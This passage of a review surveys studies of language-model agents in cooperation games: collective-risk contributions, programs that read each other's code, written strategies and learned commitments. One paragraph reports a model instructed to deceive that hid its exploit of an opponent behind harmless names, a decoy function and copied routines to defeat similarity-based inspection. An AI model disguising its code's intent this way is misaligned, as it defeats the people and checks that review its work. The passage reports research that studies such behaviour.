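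Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a fair share at high risk, and only when it was told in the prompt that nothing mattered except its own final payoff. Telling the models this also reduced most of the contributions at zero risk, but making the wording more neutral did not do so alone.

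In separate conversations, Huynh and colleagues asked models whether it was worth more on average to contribute 2 every round and reach the target or to contribute nothing and miss it. Several models ranked the options correctly and reversed the ranking as the risk rose, but they kept contributing the same amount.

The models also adapted poorly to other players. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, the group could not reach the target, and when all five always contributed 4, they reached it without the model's help. In both cases the best response is to keep everything, but no model did. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

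These models look far more cooperative than the ones in CoopEval, but the comparison doesn't show that the newer models are more generous, because the two studies used different instructions and games. CoopEval instructed its models to maximise their own points. The basic prompt in the collective-risk game gave the player no goal, stated that the group "must" reach the target and contained two hints at equal shares. In that game, contributing a fair share can also be in a player's own interest when the risk is high.

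The result shows that a designer who leaves the decision to a model may still get something close to a fixed policy. A designer might have written a rule like "Contribute 2 each round", but here nobody chose it or checked where it fits. The rule also leaves no room for error. If five players contribute exactly 20 each and a sixth stops before the last round, the pool ends at 118, 2 units short of the target. At a risk of 90%, the five then expect 2 units each instead of 20. Groups that contributed more than they needed could absorb such a shortfall.

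Selection favours different models depending on whom they play with. Within one group, whoever contributes less earns more, whether or not the group succeeds. So when Huynh and colleagues simulated selection in a single group of six, the lowest contributor spread and the group succeeded less often. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, the model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk. An agent that contributes too little makes any group it joins more likely to fail, so it is in failed groups more often than other agents are.

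### Models that write a program beforehand

A language model can also write the policy in the designer's place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such policies. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the strategies when the experimenters removed comments and revealing class names, and about 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. Strategies that used chance were harder to predict.

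An error rate of 12% is well below the 40% limit for two CliqueBots with the payoffs used here. But that limit is for random mistakes, and an opponent's code can be designed to exploit the cases that a reader gets wrong.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The model saw the opponent's previous program before writing its own, and its program could read the opponent's current code while playing. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, after which the models could rewrite them, for ten versions in all. The experimenters gave the model one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it as cooperatively as possible, or maximise it and deceive the opponent where that helps.

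One study tested cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents in two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin it collects but loses 2 points whenever a coin of its own colour is taken by the other player. All three types of agent generally earned most against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but deception didn't give an agent a substantial advantage over its opponents.

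In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent worked out that its opponent always headed for coins by a simple rule and never reacted to the agent's code. It planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose its own move accordingly, while hiding this behind harmless names, a decoy function and routines copied from the opponent's program. The program it submitted kept everything except the decoy. A reader that judged programs by how similar their text looked might have thought it was closely related to the program it was exploiting.

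The programs read each other's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and more like tit for tat, which uses only the opponent's last move. The models still adapted to each other, but mostly by rewriting their programs between matches. Cooperation in later versions therefore depended more on repeated play than on reading the other program's code, which is what makes program equilibrium possible in a single meeting.

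The experimenters simulated selection among the three types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, but in the Coin Game the plain score-maximisers always took over. A good cooperative strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma is short and well known, while the Coin Game also requires a program to plan movements.

In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were meant to cooperate with similar programs. The two sides wrote their programs independently, and the programs played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. This approach is much less fragile than comparing two texts character by character. However, the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs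 that did this would cooperate for all 20 rounds even if the comparison told them nothing, so the result doesn't show that similarity caused the cooperation.

### Written strategies and responses to written code

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate?*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma instead of choosing one move at a time. They asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then simulated populations in which the successful ones spread. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which model wrote them. A designer who asks a model for "a cooperative strategy" therefore also gets that model's tendencies, such as how readily its strategies retaliate or forgive.

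Written strategies don't reliably protect cooperation either. Huynh and colleagues cite a study in which three models wrote strategies for a simpler collective-risk game. Copying the highest earners led larger groups to selfish, wasteful results.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to write, test and improve a program for each player in response to the other player's code. The two players took turns updating their programs. In three small games, the programs quickly reached the best joint result. One of these games gives each player 11 if they coordinate on the best pair of acts, but takes 30 from each if one chooses the most rewarding act and the other chooses the second most rewarding. In a harder game, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, performance went up and down, and the method kept the best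 pair of programs it had found.

Both players received the same payoff in the small games and had to work together in the other game, so neither could gain by exploiting its partner. The results therefore concern coordination, as in Regan's game with two buttons. The method would also have trouble with a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. The model reads the other player's program before writing its own, but the program it writes doesn't read anything when it runs, and defecting is the most profitable reply to a program that can't react.

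### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) let agents learn by trial and error when to bind themselves to a joint plan. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide separately whether to commit to the plan they form. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the plan. If anyone refuses, every agent chooses its action freely.

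In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can cooperate without risk by accepting a plan for mutual cooperation that takes effect only if the other agent is bound as well. It gains nothing by refusing the plan if it expects the other agent to defect when neither is bound. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although mutual defection is still one.

The agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When they had no joint commitment, the same agents learned to defect, and their probability of cooperating fell towards zero. Zhu and colleagues compared the method with several others:

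| Method | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|
| **Learned voluntary commitment** | Mutual cooperation |
| **Mediator that maximises total payoff** | Second-best performance |
| **The same mediator, limited to plans that agents would want to follow** | Didn't settle on cooperation or defection |
| **Learned contracts with payments** | Mutual defection |
| **Independent learning** | Mutual defection |

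Contracts did best in CoopEval but failed here, so a mechanism's success depends on whether the agents can find a good way to use it. A language model can write a sensible contract after reading the rules once. The learning agents had to find one by trial and error, without hand-written rules to narrow the possibilities, and settled into defection after a few attempts.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at how the trained agent responds to a partner that always proposes to defect. The agent refuses to commit to cooperating and defects as well, so the partner can't exploit it. But it also accepts plans in which it defects while its partner cooperates. In this it resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

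Committing for several rounds at once helped trained agents in a game where no joint plan for a single round benefited both. One agent could give up 1 so that the other gained 2, but neither would do so without a commitment. The agents agreed to take turns, which earned each an average of 0.5 per round instead of 0.

One version of the training was not purely selfish, because it penalised agents for proposing plans that would leave anybody worse off than acting freely. With this penalty, groups of up to ten agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time in a public goods game. Each agent could still refuse a plan, but it had learned to consider the others' interests when proposing one. A designer would have to choose to train an agent this way, and a rival designer might not.

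### Do these studies compare the same agent in both arrangements?

The experiments with people come closest to comparing the two approaches directly, because participants faced the same dilemma and either acted themselves or decided beforehand what a machine would do. But in the collective-risk game, delegating also stopped people from reacting to each other between rounds, so timing wasn't the only difference.

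| | What differed between the conditions | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Tewolde and colleagues** | The same models played the same games with and without each mechanism | The models always chose when they acted, and the mechanisms changed their options, payoffs or information |
| **Huynh and colleagues** | Risk, wording and partners | Nobody fixed a policy for the models beforehand |
| **Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner** | The instructions given to the model that wrote the programs | Transparency, repetition and prompting all affected play, and no model chose its moves directly |
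| **Willis and colleagues** | The model that wrote the strategy and the attitude requested | Repetition and prompting may explain the cooperation |
| **Lin and colleagues** | The game, and how often the model had revised its program | The players had no conflict of interest |
| **Zhu and colleagues** | Whether the same learning agents had a joint commitment | The agents decided at each step whether to be bound |

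An experiment could separate these influences by giving one model a single Prisoner's Dilemma under four conditions. In the first two, the model would have no information about the other side and would either choose an act on the spot or fix one beforehand. In the third, it would see the other side's program before choosing an act. In the fourth, it would write a program that can read the other program. The first two conditions would show whether timing alone matters, as it seems to for people. The other two would show whether a model cooperates because it can read its partner's policy or because its partner can read and respond to its own.
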